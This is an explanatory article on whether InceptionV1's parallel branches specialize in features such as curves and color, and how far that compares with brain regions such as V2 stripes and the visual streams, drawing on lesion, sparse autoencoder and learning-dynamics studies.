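# Branch specialization in InceptionV1 and the comparison with brain regions

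## Branches in a neural network and specialized regions in the brain

Branch specialization occurs when related features gather in one of several parallel branches of an artificial neural network more than they would by chance. A feature here is something in the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a patch of color. Voss, Goh and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Branch Specialization* (April 2021). The group worked at the AI company OpenAI and was studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They reported that neurons with related functions tend to end up in the same branch. In one layer, for instance, all the neurons related to curves are in just one of the four branches. They called the result a kind of "neural network brain region".

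Voss and colleagues compared the branches to the visual cortex, the auditory cortex, Broca's area and Wernicke's area. Textbooks tie Broca's area to producing speech and Wernicke's to understanding it, though the accepted account of both has grown more complicated. Voss and colleagues added a smaller-scale example from V2, an early stage of the visual cortex in primates. V2 contains different types of stripes. According to the account they relied on, neurons in one type respond to orientation or brightness, and another type contains color-selective neurons. Patrick Mineault suggested this example after reading a first draft, and it is the closest match of the five because the branches of a network also divide partly by color. All these areas seemed comparable to branches because neuroscientists find the same functions in the same places from one person to the next, and Voss and colleagues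 kept finding similar specializations in different networks.

"Branch Specialization" describes the analogy with neuroscience as tempting, but the researchers "hesitate to claim explicit parallels to neuroscience". They said they lacked expertise in the field and were uncertain how useful the connection is. They suggested only that branch specialization might be worth considering as a model of how specialization emerges in biological neural networks. They did not argue that findings about brain regions carry over to branches. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, found the parallels striking in a comment written for the same page, but they also saw major differences and many open questions.

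The article was part of the Circuits thread, a series of short papers and invited commentaries in the online journal Distill, in which researchers tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and connection by connection. The thread was meant to be exploratory. Distill went on hiatus three months after the article came out (Distill, 2021).

### What a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes them through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Repeating this at every position produces a map of how strongly each patch matches the filter.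 The next layer does the same to the previous layer's maps, so its filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns in the photograph.

The Circuits papers usually count a filter and its whole map as one neuron. The layer mixed3a therefore has only 256 neurons, although its 28-by-28 maps contain about 200,000 values for each photograph.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, defines a feature more exactly as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. In practice, the essay mostly treats single neurons as features. Its standard example is a family of curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each has its own preferred angle, and together they cover the full circle of angles. According to *Curve Detectors*, a later article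 in the thread, brightness, texture and color have little effect on their responses.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most, or they can generate an image using feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise. They calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shift all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without further constraints, this produces images full of fine-grained static that strongly activate the neuron but don't look like photographs. To reduce the static, the researchers penalize abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, or jitter and rotate the image between steps. If the finished picture is full of arcs, a person labels the neuron a curve detector.

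In a photograph, the curve may only accompany whatever the neuron really responds to, whereas everything in an optimized picture is there because it raised the activation. But a single optimized picture may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron whose optimized picture resembled the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different pictures, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also fired for a spoon of about the right color.

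Some neurons can't be described by a single label. One in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such cases to superposition, in which a network represents features with overlapping combinations of neurons and can therefore hold more features than it has neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features. At least some neurons that had been uninterpretable on their own turned out to contribute to interpretable features. This matters for claims about branches that rely on sorting neurons by label, because a label may describe only part of what a neuron does.

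### One Inception block, step by step

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which was designed at Google for that year's ImageNet competition and set a new record there for image classification. Its designers wanted it to process an image at several scales at once without using too much computation, so they created the Inception block, a group of layers that splits into four branches and joins up again. InceptionV1 has nine of these blocks in a row, and mixed3a is the first.

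Every branch of mixed3a receives the same input, 192 numbers at each of the 28 by 28 positions, but processes it differently.

| Branch | First step | Second step | Neurons in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 64 filters that cover a single position | none | 64 |
| 3x3 | 96 filters that cover a single position | 128 filters that cover 3 by 3 positions | 128 |
| 5x5 | 16 filters that cover a single position | 32 filters that cover 5 by 5 positions | 32 |
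| Pooling | the largest value in each small neighborhood | 32 filters that cover a single position | 32 |

The block then stacks the four sets of maps into one output of 256 neurons, and the next block, mixed3b, takes all 256 as its input. The branches are therefore separate only within the block. Voss and colleagues define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily lacks access to information which parallel layers are passing forward.

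The 5x5 branch begins with a small step to save computation. A filter that covers 25 positions, with 192 numbers at each, needs 4,800 weights, so 32 such filters would need 153,600. Putting 16 single-position filters first reduces the total to about a tenth of that, with 3,072 weights in the first step and 12,800 in the second. As a result, the 32 neurons at the end of the branch must compute their responses from only 16 numbers per position, and the other branches in the block can't use those numbers.

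Voss and colleagues describe the 5x5 branch as the smallest of the four, which is only roughly right according to the figures of Szegedy and colleagues. The 5x5 branch ties with the pooling branch in mixed3a, at 32 neurons each, and is larger than the pooling branch in mixed3b, at 96 neurons to 64. It still makes up only an eighth of the layer in mixed3a and a fifth in mixed3b.

Szegedy and colleagues chose the number and size of the filters but did not assign color to one branch or curves to another. The network learned its weights, and therefore its features, in training. The designers took some of their inspiration from neuroscience. They reasoned that units with correlated outputs belong together, and cited the Hebbian principle that neurons that fire together wire together. But they also warned that it was questionable whether this reasoning explained the network's success.

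### How neuroscientists tell that a region is specialized

In neuroscience, functional specialization means that a particular part of the brain serves a particular function. The modern version of this idea includes a second principle, integration. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe both principles. Under integration, no region is sufficient by itself for any cognitive, sensory or motor function, and a region's contribution depends on the regions it receives input from and sends output to. A region's function is also hard to identify. Researchers have connected the hippocampus with more than twenty functions, including episodic memory, novelty detection, navigation and imagining scenes, partly because researchers in each field tested for the functions that already interested them.

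There are three main kinds of evidence, and recordings are the most direct. A researcher places an electrode near a nerve cell, shows the animal various pictures and notes which ones make the cell fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual cortex of cats this way in the 1950s. Searching a photo collection for images that activate an artificial neuron is much the same procedure.

Brain imaging covers far more tissue in less detail. A scanner measures changes in activity across whole regions while a volunteer does two tasks that ideally differ in a single mental process. The researcher then attributes that process to the regions where activity differs. Genon and colleagues point out that this method assumes researchers can add one mental process to a task without changing the others, but the harder task may simply demand more attention.

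The oldest evidence for specialized brain regions comes from lesions. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke studied patients whose brain damage had impaired their language in particular ways. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., a patient who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgery removed most of his hippocampus.

A lesion can show whether a brain region contributes to a task, which the region's activity alone cannot show. A region that becomes active whenever a person recognizes a face may be doing the recognizing, or it may be receiving a signal that plays no part in recognition. Damage to the region should impair recognition only in the first case. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods in animals, treats changes in activity as a typical first step and interference with the region as the test of cause. *The return of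 the lesion for localization and therapy* mentions the term "causality gap" for what imaging lacks.

Feature visualization establishes a cause, as Olah and colleagues say, because the curves in the optimized picture make the neuron fire. But it doesn't show whether InceptionV1 would get worse at recognizing anything in particular if someone switched the neuron off. Voss and colleagues sorted neurons by their responses and analyzed the weights between layers, but they didn't report lesioning a branch.

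### A double dissociation

Results from a single lesion can be misleading, so neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to area B impairs Y but not X. A well-known case is Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin's work on monkeys, which concerns the two visual streams that Nolan and Hawes gave as an example of branching in the brain. The ventral stream runs from the back of the brain down into the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe.

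*Varieties of imagery and perception* describes an experiment in which monkeys earned a reward either by choosing a shape or by choosing the food container closest to a landmark. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex on both sides had severe difficulty telling shapes apart, but could still judge locations. This result alone might only mean that shapes are harder to judge than locations, and that any damage to vision affects the harder task first.

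The monkeys with damage to both parietal lobes had severe difficulty with locations but could still tell shapes apart. If shapes were the harder task, these animals should have failed at shapes too. No ranking of the two tasks by difficulty fits both groups, so the tasks must depend at least partly on different tissue. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, add that in one of the underlying studies the deficit in judging distance grew with the extent of the parietal lesion, while the ability to tell patterns apart stayed intact.

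The same argument has come up about faces. Some patients lose the ability to identify faces but still recognize other objects, which a skeptic could explain by saying that faces are just very difficult objects. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* cites a patient known as CK, whose case weakens that explanation because he could identify faces but struggled with everyday objects.

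A double dissociation shows that two areas do different work, but not what that work is. Ungerleider and Mishkin called their streams "what" and "where", but *Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space* reports that monkeys with a parietal lesion on one side often reach inaccurately with the hand opposite the lesion and more accurately with the other. These monkeys evidently know where the target is, so their deficit is not purely visual.

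Lesion studies can also miss a function or assign it to the wrong region. Genon and colleagues stress degeneracy, the ability of different brain systems to produce the same behavior, which means that losing a region that contributes to a behavior may have no noticeable effect. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, showed that the standard way of mapping lesions in patients mislocates functions because natural damage tends to affect certain areas together. Artificial networks largely avoid this mislocation because a researcher can switch off only the neurons being studied. Degeneracy remains a problem, since another branch may carry enough of the same information to compensate for the loss.

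Karl Lashley, an American psychologist of the early twentieth century, doubted that functions such as memory were located in any particular part of the brain. Rats in his experiments could still find their way through a maze after small lesions and did badly only after large ones. He concluded that intact tissue can take over the work of destroyed tissue, a principle he called equipotentiality. Later researchers successfully challenged this principle as a general rule and tied language and the senses to particular areas, but learning has proved much harder to localize.

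The comparison with InceptionV1 raises three questions. The first is whether its branches specialize, after accounting for chance and the different sizes of their filters. The second is whether brain regions specialize in the same sense and for the same reason. Nolan and Hawes note that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms, while nothing specified what the branches should specialize in. The third is how much knowing that a branch has specialized helps a researcher understand how the network works.

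## What specializes in InceptionV1's branches, and why

In InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white parts of a picture from colored ones are in the 5x5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, Voss and colleagues counted 30 neurons related to curves, including detectors for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the 5x5 branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 neurons. The same branch also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components as the curve detectors. In mixed4a, the 5x5 branch seemed to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the researchers could not confirm this with a count because they had no full taxonomy of that layer.

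### The odds of a chance result

The 5x5 branch of mixed3a has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If the layer's nine color-related detectors were placed at random, the chance that all nine would land in that branch is the number of ways to choose nine neurons from the branch divided by the number of ways to choose nine from the layer. This is C(32, 9) / C(256, 9), or about 2.5 in a billion. The same calculation for the curves gives C(96, 30) / C(480, 30), or about 1.7 in 10^23.

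Random placement is therefore not a plausible explanation. The exact figures are less reliable, because they are correct only if the categories were chosen in advance. But even if the researchers had tried a thousand different groups of nine neurons, the probability that any of them would fall entirely within the 5x5 branch of mixed3a by chance would be at most 2.5 in a million.

The choice of categories is harder to correct for. The curve group combines several families of neurons, and a broader group that included the boundary detectors would not have given a perfect score. The calculation also treats the 30 neurons as independent draws, although many are near-copies that respond to slightly different angles. If each of the five kinds named above had gone to one branch as a block, the chance of all five landing in the 5x5 branch would still be small, at roughly one in 3,000, but far larger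 than 1.7 in 10^23.

### Recounting with sparse autoencoders

Both counts sort neurons by label, and superposition makes labels unreliable. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) first trained sparse autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would be in the branch with the most suitable filter size. Training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b then showed that superposition across branches was much more significant than expected.

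For each feature, Gorton measured the share of its positive weight that fell on neurons in the 5x5 branch. The share ranged from close to zero to about 80%, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. The features most concentrated in the 5x5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors. This supports a weaker form of the 2021 finding about curves, in which curve features are concentrated in one branch but also use neurons outside it.

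Specialization is less clear in later layers. For *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, allowing only the 32 strongest features to be active at once. The 5x5 branch of mixed4a seemed to favor complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had thought. In the next four layers, the 5x5 branch tended to favor animals: particular poses and positions in mixed4b, a mixture in mixed4c, and body parts and dog breeds in mixed4d and mixed4e. Color features in mixed4d relied mostly on the 1x1 branch.

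These are selected examples, and the shares look less impressive given the size of the branch. They are also ambiguous because neither author specifies the norm used to measure a feature's total weight. If it is a plain sum, a feature spread evenly over the layer would have a share equal to the branch's share of neurons. If it is the usual Euclidean length, the share would be the square root of that, which is a good deal higher.

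| Layer and features | 5x5 branch's share of neurons | Even spread, by length | Reported share on the 5x5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b, most concentrated features (Gorton) | 20% | 45% | about 80% |
| mixed4c, an animal feature (Bozoukov) | 12.5% | 35% | about 40% |
| mixed4d, animal parts (Bozoukov) | 12.1% | 35% | 40% to 60% |

The mixed3b result is well above an even spread on both readings. The mixed4c feature has more than three times its expected share on one reading and barely more than its expected share on the other. Bozoukov also proposes that similar features stay in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer. The animal features of mixed4b and mixed4c fit this proposal, but color fits it poorly because the color-related detectors of mixed3a were in the 5x5 branch.

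### Is it just the size of the filters?

A curve with a radius of 60 pixels extends across many positions in a layer's maps, so a filter that covers 25 positions has an advantage over one that covers a single position. Szegedy and colleagues included larger filters to capture patterns that are more spread out. Perhaps curves are concentrated in the 5x5 branch because of its larger filters, and not because the branches are separate.

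Voss and colleagues raised this problem themselves and answered that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with relatively similar features at the same scale. If filter size were all that mattered, the 5x5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and the 5x5 branch of mixed3b should contain color detectors, but neither does. This is a good argument that filter size isn't the whole cause, but it doesn't show that filter size plays no part, because the two layers have different inputs. Mixed3b can build curves from simpler shapes already detected in mixed3a, so a large filter might be most useful for different features in the two layers.

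*Branch Specialization* also links clear specialization to branches that make up a small part of their layer. By the figures of Szegedy and colleagues, however, the 5x5 branch is the smallest on its own in only one of the nine blocks, mixed4a. The pooling branch is as small as the 5x5 branch in mixed3a and smaller in mixed3b, yet it contains none of the nine color-related detectors and none of the 30 curve-related ones. Being small is evidently not enough for a branch to develop these detectors. But the pooling branch has only 1x1 filters, so filter size may still matter.

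A cleaner test needs branches with filters of the same size, and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, comes close to providing one. Its designers split the first two layers into equal halves to train them on two graphics processors, and the halves could not exchange information until after the second layer. One half developed black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, while the other developed detectors for broad patches of color. Filter size can't explain this difference because it was the same in both halves.

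The split between color and black-and-white reappeared whenever researchers retrained AlexNet, although the two halves could swap roles. Voss and colleagues also found it in other architectures whose first few layers were split in two, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They predicted from the weights of unbranched networks that additional branches would also divide by frequency, the fineness of a pattern. To test this, they built a small network with four branches in its first layer. The branches seemed to specialize as predicted, in fine black-and-white patterns, medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, medium color patterns, and coarse color patterns.

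The evidence for repeated specialization is strongest in these first layers. In AlexNet's later layers, the researchers saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that the patterns were real. Branches that specialize in curves seemed quite common in other networks, but the researchers had carefully characterized only one, the 5x5 branch of mixed3b.

### Lesions in a toy network

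In *What Matters In Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) directly tested filter type and separation by building small networks with two branches and lesioning them. The inputs were synthetic images of striped patches. In the first experiment, the network had to report the angle of the stripes and the average color of the image. One branch was convolutional, which suits detecting edges. The other was fully connected, so each of its neurons received the whole image, which suits averaging.

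After training, Li and Deza set the output of one branch to zero and measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's answers and the correct ones. On the angle task, the error was 0.0074 both for the intact network and for the convolutional branch alone. With the fully connected branch alone, it rose to 0.3367, the same as with both branches set to zero, so the fully connected branch contributed nothing to judging angles. The pattern was reversed for color, which makes this a double dissociation. The same division appeared in all ten training runs, each with different random starting weights, and it persisted when Li and Deza made one task count for much more than the other.

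When branches differ in kind, their design can predict what they will do, which supports the filter-size explanation for InceptionV1. But in a second experiment, *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* reports specialization between two identical convolutional branches trained on angle and stripe size. Over five runs, the average error on angle was 0.0079 with the intact network, 0.0498 or 0.2724 with only one branch working, depending on which one, and 0.3381 with neither. The split was less complete than in the first experiment, and both branches sometimes helped with angles. Still, one branch became much more important than the other without any advantage in design.

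Specialization also depended on the training schedule. When Li and Deza alternated the two tasks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), each branch took on one task completely. When they switched every ten epochs, both branches contributed to both tasks. The error on angle rose from 0.0835 in the intact network to 0.1247 without the less important branch and 0.2453 without the more important one. In these experiments, the researchers chose the two tasks in advance, and the network had to output two numbers. InceptionV1 had a single task, and its curve detectors are intermediate steps toward it.

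### When identical branches do not specialize

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied larger sets of branches that had the same structure but different random starting weights. They trained a classifier with 16 such branches on small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. Some branches became important for particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. Specialization could also span several classes. One branch was most confident on close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another on pictures of their whole bodies.

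Other networks with parallel branches show much less specialization. In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) trained networks with up to 46 identical branches and switched the branches off one at a time. They found no clear specialization by category unless they steered each category of input toward a chosen branch. In their ImageNet network, the effect of switching off a single branch was indistinguishable from noise for every category. Part of this evidence is weak, because their main score measures only whether a category depends most on the branch they picked for it, and there is no reason to expect that match without steering. They also looked for branches that handle categories such as kinds of animals, but a branch could specialize in curves without favoring any category.

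*ParVL* (2026) describes a model for images and text with four parallel vision branches and four language branches. On reading text in images, the vision branches differed by 0.1 points, and the language branches' averages ranged from 74.5 to 75.8. The paper treats these differences as quirks of one trained model and notes that stable specialization would have to recur across training runs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) also found that structural modularity does not generally guarantee functional specialization. In their toy networks, specialization emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Color and edge orientation may be easier to separate than the skills needed to read a sign or classify a dog, which would help explain why AlexNet's split is so reliable.

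### Why related features might gather

Voss and colleagues propose that a positive feedback loop within a branch causes it to specialize. Suppose that, early in training, the first step of a branch happens to produce slightly more fragments of arcs than other fragments. Neurons in the second step can then reduce the network's error most easily by combining arcs into curves. As they come to depend on arcs, training strengthens the arc detectors in the first step, which makes it easier for more curve-related neurons to form. Detectors for spirals and circles can use the same fragments, as can some eye and boundary detectors.

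The small first step of the 5x5 branch makes this idea somewhat plausible. In mixed3a, for example, the branch's 32 neurons all draw on the same 16 numbers per position, so it helps greatly if they need similar information. Voss and colleagues called the loop an intuition and labeled their diagram of it hypothetical. They did not follow the weights through training to see whether it occurs. Li and Deza also expected such a loop in their own networks but left the question to future work.

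Brokman and Gilboa offer a reason why other branches don't learn the same features. When a network adds up the outputs of several branches to get its answer, the training signal for each weight is the product of two factors, one that depends on the individual branch and one that depends on the error of the whole network. Once any branch has brought the total error on an example close to zero, the second factor is close to zero for every branch, and the example no longer changes any of them. So when one branch learns something first, training no longer pushes the others to learn it.

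### Competition between pathways

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) works out this competition mathematically for linear networks. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, without replacing negative totals with zero. Several pathways receive the same input, and the network adds up their outputs. In this theory, a feature is an independent pattern of correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs. Each feature has a target strength, and training must make the pathways' strengths for that feature add up to it.

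In a simplified version with one feature, a pathway with L layers, each with the same weight w, has a total strength of w^L. Training changes w at a rate proportional to w^(L-1) times the strength still missing. The missing strength is the same for all pathways, so their growth rates differ only by the factor w^(L-1). A weight 10% larger than another pathway's grows 1.1^(L-1) times as fast.

With two layers, the larger weight grows 1.1 times as fast as the smaller one, which keeps it exactly 10% ahead. With eight layers, it grows 1.95 times as fast, so the lead widens until its pathway has supplied nearly all the missing strength and left little for the other to learn. Small random differences in the starting weights are enough to cause this. In simulations with two pathways, Shi and colleagues found that features were split more or less evenly at a depth of two layers. By seven layers, each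 of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway, and which pathway that was varied with the starting weights. Nonlinear networks showed the same general trend.

This explains why a feature ends up in one pathway, but not why related features end up together. The pathways compete for each feature separately, and nothing in the mathematics makes the pathway that wins a curve at 30 degrees likely to win the curve at 45 degrees as well. Shi and colleagues caution that separate features need not prefer different pathways, so all of them could end up in one.

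The outcome also depends on the size of the training steps. Shi and colleagues assumed that the weights change in infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that solutions with a feature in a single pathway are sharp, meaning that the error rises steeply if the weights move slightly. Sharing the feature equally among H pathways of L layers each multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L-1). For two pathways of eight layers, this reduces the sharpness by about 40%.

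Training with large steps can't settle in a sharp solution because it keeps overshooting. In Kim and Lee's analysis, training starts as Shi and colleagues predicted, with one pathway taking over the feature. The weights then begin to oscillate, which moves the feature's strength back toward the other pathways until the solution is flat enough for the step size. Moderately large steps leave the feature partly shared, and larger ones can spread it evenly across the pathways. Kim and Lee observed the same reversal in a small three-layer nonlinear network.

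Neither result carries over easily to InceptionV1, whose branches contain at most two convolutions before they rejoin. In the simplified version of the theory, a pathway's early lead doesn't grow when there are only two layers. Kim and Lee's factor also equals one at that depth, so sharing a feature doesn't make the solution flatter. AlexNet's halves are also separate for only two layers at the start of the network, yet they divide color from black-and-white every time. Factors that these linear models leave out are more likely causes there, such as the advantage of placing features that need the same inputs in the same branch.

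## How far the comparison with brain regions holds

The comparison between branches and brain regions depends on three premises: that a branch is specialized in the same sense as a brain region, that training alone can produce specialization like the brain's, and that brains specialize for the same reason as networks.

### Is a branch specialized in the way a brain region is?

Neuroscientists can use lesions as well as responses as evidence that a brain region is specialized, but Voss and colleagues had no lesion evidence for InceptionV1's branches. Their examples from the brain also vary in how well they fit. The visual and auditory cortex are poor matches because they handle input from different sense organs, whereas the four branches of an Inception block all receive the same input. Each of these cortical regions also contains many smaller areas with their own functions.

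Evelina Fedorenko and Idan Blank argued in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind* (2020) that Broca's area contains at least two functionally distinct parts. One responds almost only to language, while the other becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. The parts lie close together and their positions vary from person to person, so averaging brain scans over a group blurs them into one. If Fedorenko and Blank are right, the "remarkably consistent functions" that *Branch Specialization* attributes to such areas may belong to the parts of Broca's area rather than to the whole.

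The stripes in V2 fit the comparison better. *Segregation of form, color, and stereopsis in primate area 18* (Hubel and Livingstone, 1987) reports recordings from cells in macaques and squirrel monkeys. A stain for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase reveals alternating dark and pale stripes in V2, and the dark ones are either thick or thin. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the stain shows dark patches, called blobs, with paler tissue between them. Each type of stripe in V2 receives its input from a different part of V1.

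| Stripes in V2 | Input from V1 | Typical cells, according to Hubel and Livingstone |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | the blobs | many respond in opposite ways to different colors; not selective for orientation |
| Pale | the tissue between the blobs | selective for orientation; more than half respond less when a line is too long |
| Thick | a deeper layer, 4B | selective for orientation; most also respond to differences between the two eyes' images, a cue to depth |

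Later recordings showed a less clear division between the stripes. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reports averages from six studies of V2. Cells in the thin stripes were still the most selective for color, but about 40% of them were also selective for form. In the pale stripes, about 30% of cells were selective for color. The stripes therefore differ in their mixture of cells, but color-selective and form-selective cells each occur in more than one type of stripe.

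In 2003, Friedman and colleagues tested whether color and orientation are handled by separate cells. They recorded 425 neurons in V1 and 417 in V2 in awake monkeys, and measured how selective each neuron was for color and for orientation. Physiology News explains that separate populations should produce a negative correlation between the two measures, because a cell that was good at one would be poor at the other. Rentzeperis and colleagues report that the study found no correlation.

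*Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, shows color-selective and depth-selective stripes in the V2 of living people. The idea that each stripe handles only one property has weakened, however, much as Gorton's sparse autoencoders weakened the claim that curves belong to a single branch of InceptionV1. Rentzeperis and colleagues add that sorting cells into "selective" and "not selective" discards weak preferences, which may carry a good deal of information when many cells are read together. Labeling artificial neurons also discards their weak preferences.

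V2 is the best of the examples because it divides a single stage of visual processing partly by color, and because the division is a matter of degree. Its closest counterpart is AlexNet, where each half's second layer receives input only from the same half of the first layer, much as V2's thin and pale stripes receive input from different parts of V1. In an Inception block, by contrast, all the branches start from the same feature maps.

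The curve branch may also have a counterpart in the brain. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* (Jiang, Andolina and colleagues, 2021) used imaging in macaques and reported separate clusters for curves and for corners in V4, a later visual area. These clusters similarly group related shapes, but V4 has no barriers between them like those between branches.

The dorsal and ventral streams, which Nolan and Hawes chose as their example, show a double dissociation from lesions, which V2 and InceptionV1 lack. But the number of streams has become less clear. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, describes at least three pathways within the dorsal stream, a proposal for up to six systems within the ventral stream, and evidence for a third stream that handles moving social cues. Each stream also carries a mix of shape and location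 information. Simulations in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* suggest that a stream may keep some information usually associated with the other because it helps with the stream's own task.

### Can training alone produce brain-like specialization?

Patrick Mineault, who suggested the V2 example to Voss and colleagues, helped test this on the two streams. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) built a network that split after its first convolutional layer into two identical pathways. Each pathway had ten blocks of layers, and the two rejoined only at the end. The network was trained on unlabeled videos, using the present and earlier parts of each video to predict its own internal representation of what came next.

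The researchers compared the network with recordings from five areas of the mouse visual cortex, made while the mice watched natural films. Artificial and biological neurons can't be matched one to one, so the researchers compared similarities between responses. They cut the films into short segments and calculated how similar a brain area's responses were for each pair of segments. They then did the same for each layer of the network and measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed.

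A network trained with a single pathway developed representations like those of the three more ventral areas, but it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did. When the network had two pathways, one became more ventral-like and the other more dorsal-like. The match to the most dorsal area improved greatly, while the match to two of the ventral areas fell slightly. Adding more pathways brought no further improvement.

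The second pathway did not noticeably improve the network's performance on its task. The two-pathway network ranked the correct continuation among its top three candidates 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the single-pathway network, and the difference was not significant. But the two-pathway network had only 285,000 parameters, while the single-pathway network had 435,000.

Bakhtiari and colleagues also tested what each pathway was good for. The ventral-like pathway was better for recognizing objects in small photographs, while the dorsal-like pathway was better for judging which of four directions a field of dots was moving in. Even when only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway gave the right direction just under 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because these tests didn't lesion either pathway, they show what information can be read out of each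 one but not what the whole network would lose without it.

The proposed explanation is that shape and motion representations compete. To predict a video, a network has to recognize shapes regardless of how they move, and movements regardless of what is moving. A neuron whose response doesn't change with motion can't also represent motion. In a single pathway, shape representations dominate, possibly because they reduce the error more. Adding a second pathway allows motion representations to develop there.

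But when the researchers trained the same two-pathway architecture to name the action in each video, both pathways became ventral-like. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that a modular structure doesn't guarantee specialized functions. It also suggests that InceptionV1, which learned to label still photographs, is unlikely to have separate "what" and "where" branches. Its branches divide up colors and shapes, a finer division that would mostly fall within the ventral stream.

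The result has limits as a model of the brain. The two streams are less distinct in mice than in primates, although *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams* (Han, Vermaercke and Bonin, 2022) reports complementary representations in dorsal and ventral areas, based on recordings from more than 30,000 mouse neurons. Bakhtiari and colleagues also acknowledge that a different combination of labeled tasks might produce both streams. Later work makes this plausible. *From Tasks to Topology* reports that a single network trained both to classify objects and to predict how to grasp them developed distinct perceptual and visuomotor pathways, with no modular structure imposed. *STSBench* summarizes another study, in which Mineault and colleagues concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for estimating one's own motion.

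### Lesions in a network without branches

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, provide the lesion evidence that is missing for InceptionV1, but in a network with no branches. They used a version of AlexNet without the original split and trained it on unlabeled ImageNet photographs. It was trained to give different views of the same photograph similar representations while keeping the dimensions of those representations independent. The task did not refer to faces or any other category.

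They then used a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and picked out the units that responded reliably more to one category than to all the others. Here a unit is a filter at one position, so one of InceptionV1's neurons would count as many units. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, up from 14.6% before training. Selectivity in the untrained network was also weaker and did not carry over to a new set of pictures.

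To measure recognition, the researchers trained a simple readout on top of the network to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. They then set every face-selective unit to zero, in all the layers where they had found any, and measured how much accuracy fell for each category. They used half of the test photographs to identify the ten categories with the largest losses and the other half to measure those losses. Accuracy on those ten categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When the researchers set the scene-selective units to zero instead, accuracy on the same ten rose by 2.4 points. Results for the other groups of units were similar.

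ImageNet has no category for faces. Without its face units, the network had most trouble with several breeds of dog and with objects that usually appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. When Prince and colleagues instead switched off random sets of the same number of units, the losses no longer varied meaningfully between categories. This control matters for any future lesion of a branch, because removing any 96 neurons might do some harm.

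The face-selective units also predicted activity in the face regions of eight people's brains. For one such region, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.58. The average was 0.32 for a network trained only to recognize faces, even though the predictions could draw on all of its units. Training on a wide variety of pictures evidently produced more brain-like face units than training on faces alone.

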